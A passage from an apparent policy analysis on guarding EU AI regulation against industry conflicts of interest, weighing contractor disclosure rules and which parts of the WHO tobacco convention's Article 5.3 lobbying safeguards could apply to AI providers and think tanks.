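Checks on contractors can also fail because officials decide for themselves what counts as a conflict of interest. A question only about clients, for instance, might have missed Wavestone's partnership with Microsoft. The Commission could ask bidders to disclose all significant income from companies that the planned rule would affect, and publish the answers before it signs a contract. This would leave fewer eligible bidders, because most firms that understand AI also work for AI companies. Another of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that American government ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to judge such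 ties, so they might need specialist staff.

The strictest model is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco control convention, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, and to make those meetings public. They also advise governments to refuse partnerships with the industry and not to accept its voluntary codes in place of law.

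Governments do not always follow disclosure rules. In 2016 and again in 2023, the European Ombudsman criticised the European Commission for failing to ensure that all its departments were open about meetings with tobacco lobbyists. Health officials had followed stricter practices than colleagues in areas such as tax and trade, so companies could still make their case to other departments.

The guidelines are based on the premise that the tobacco industry's interests can never be reconciled with public health. Few people would say this about the AI industry, whose products have many beneficial uses. Regulators also depend on model providers for technical information, so allowing only strictly necessary meetings could have made the Code of Practice unworkable.

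Parts of Article 5.3 could work without that assumption. Officials could hold technical meetings with providers, publish the minutes, and refuse sponsored dinners and joint events. They could also apply the same rules to anyone who speaks for a provider, including trade associations and think tanks presenting work that a provider paid for. Applying the rules to think tanks would depend on the think tanks disclosing who paid for the work.
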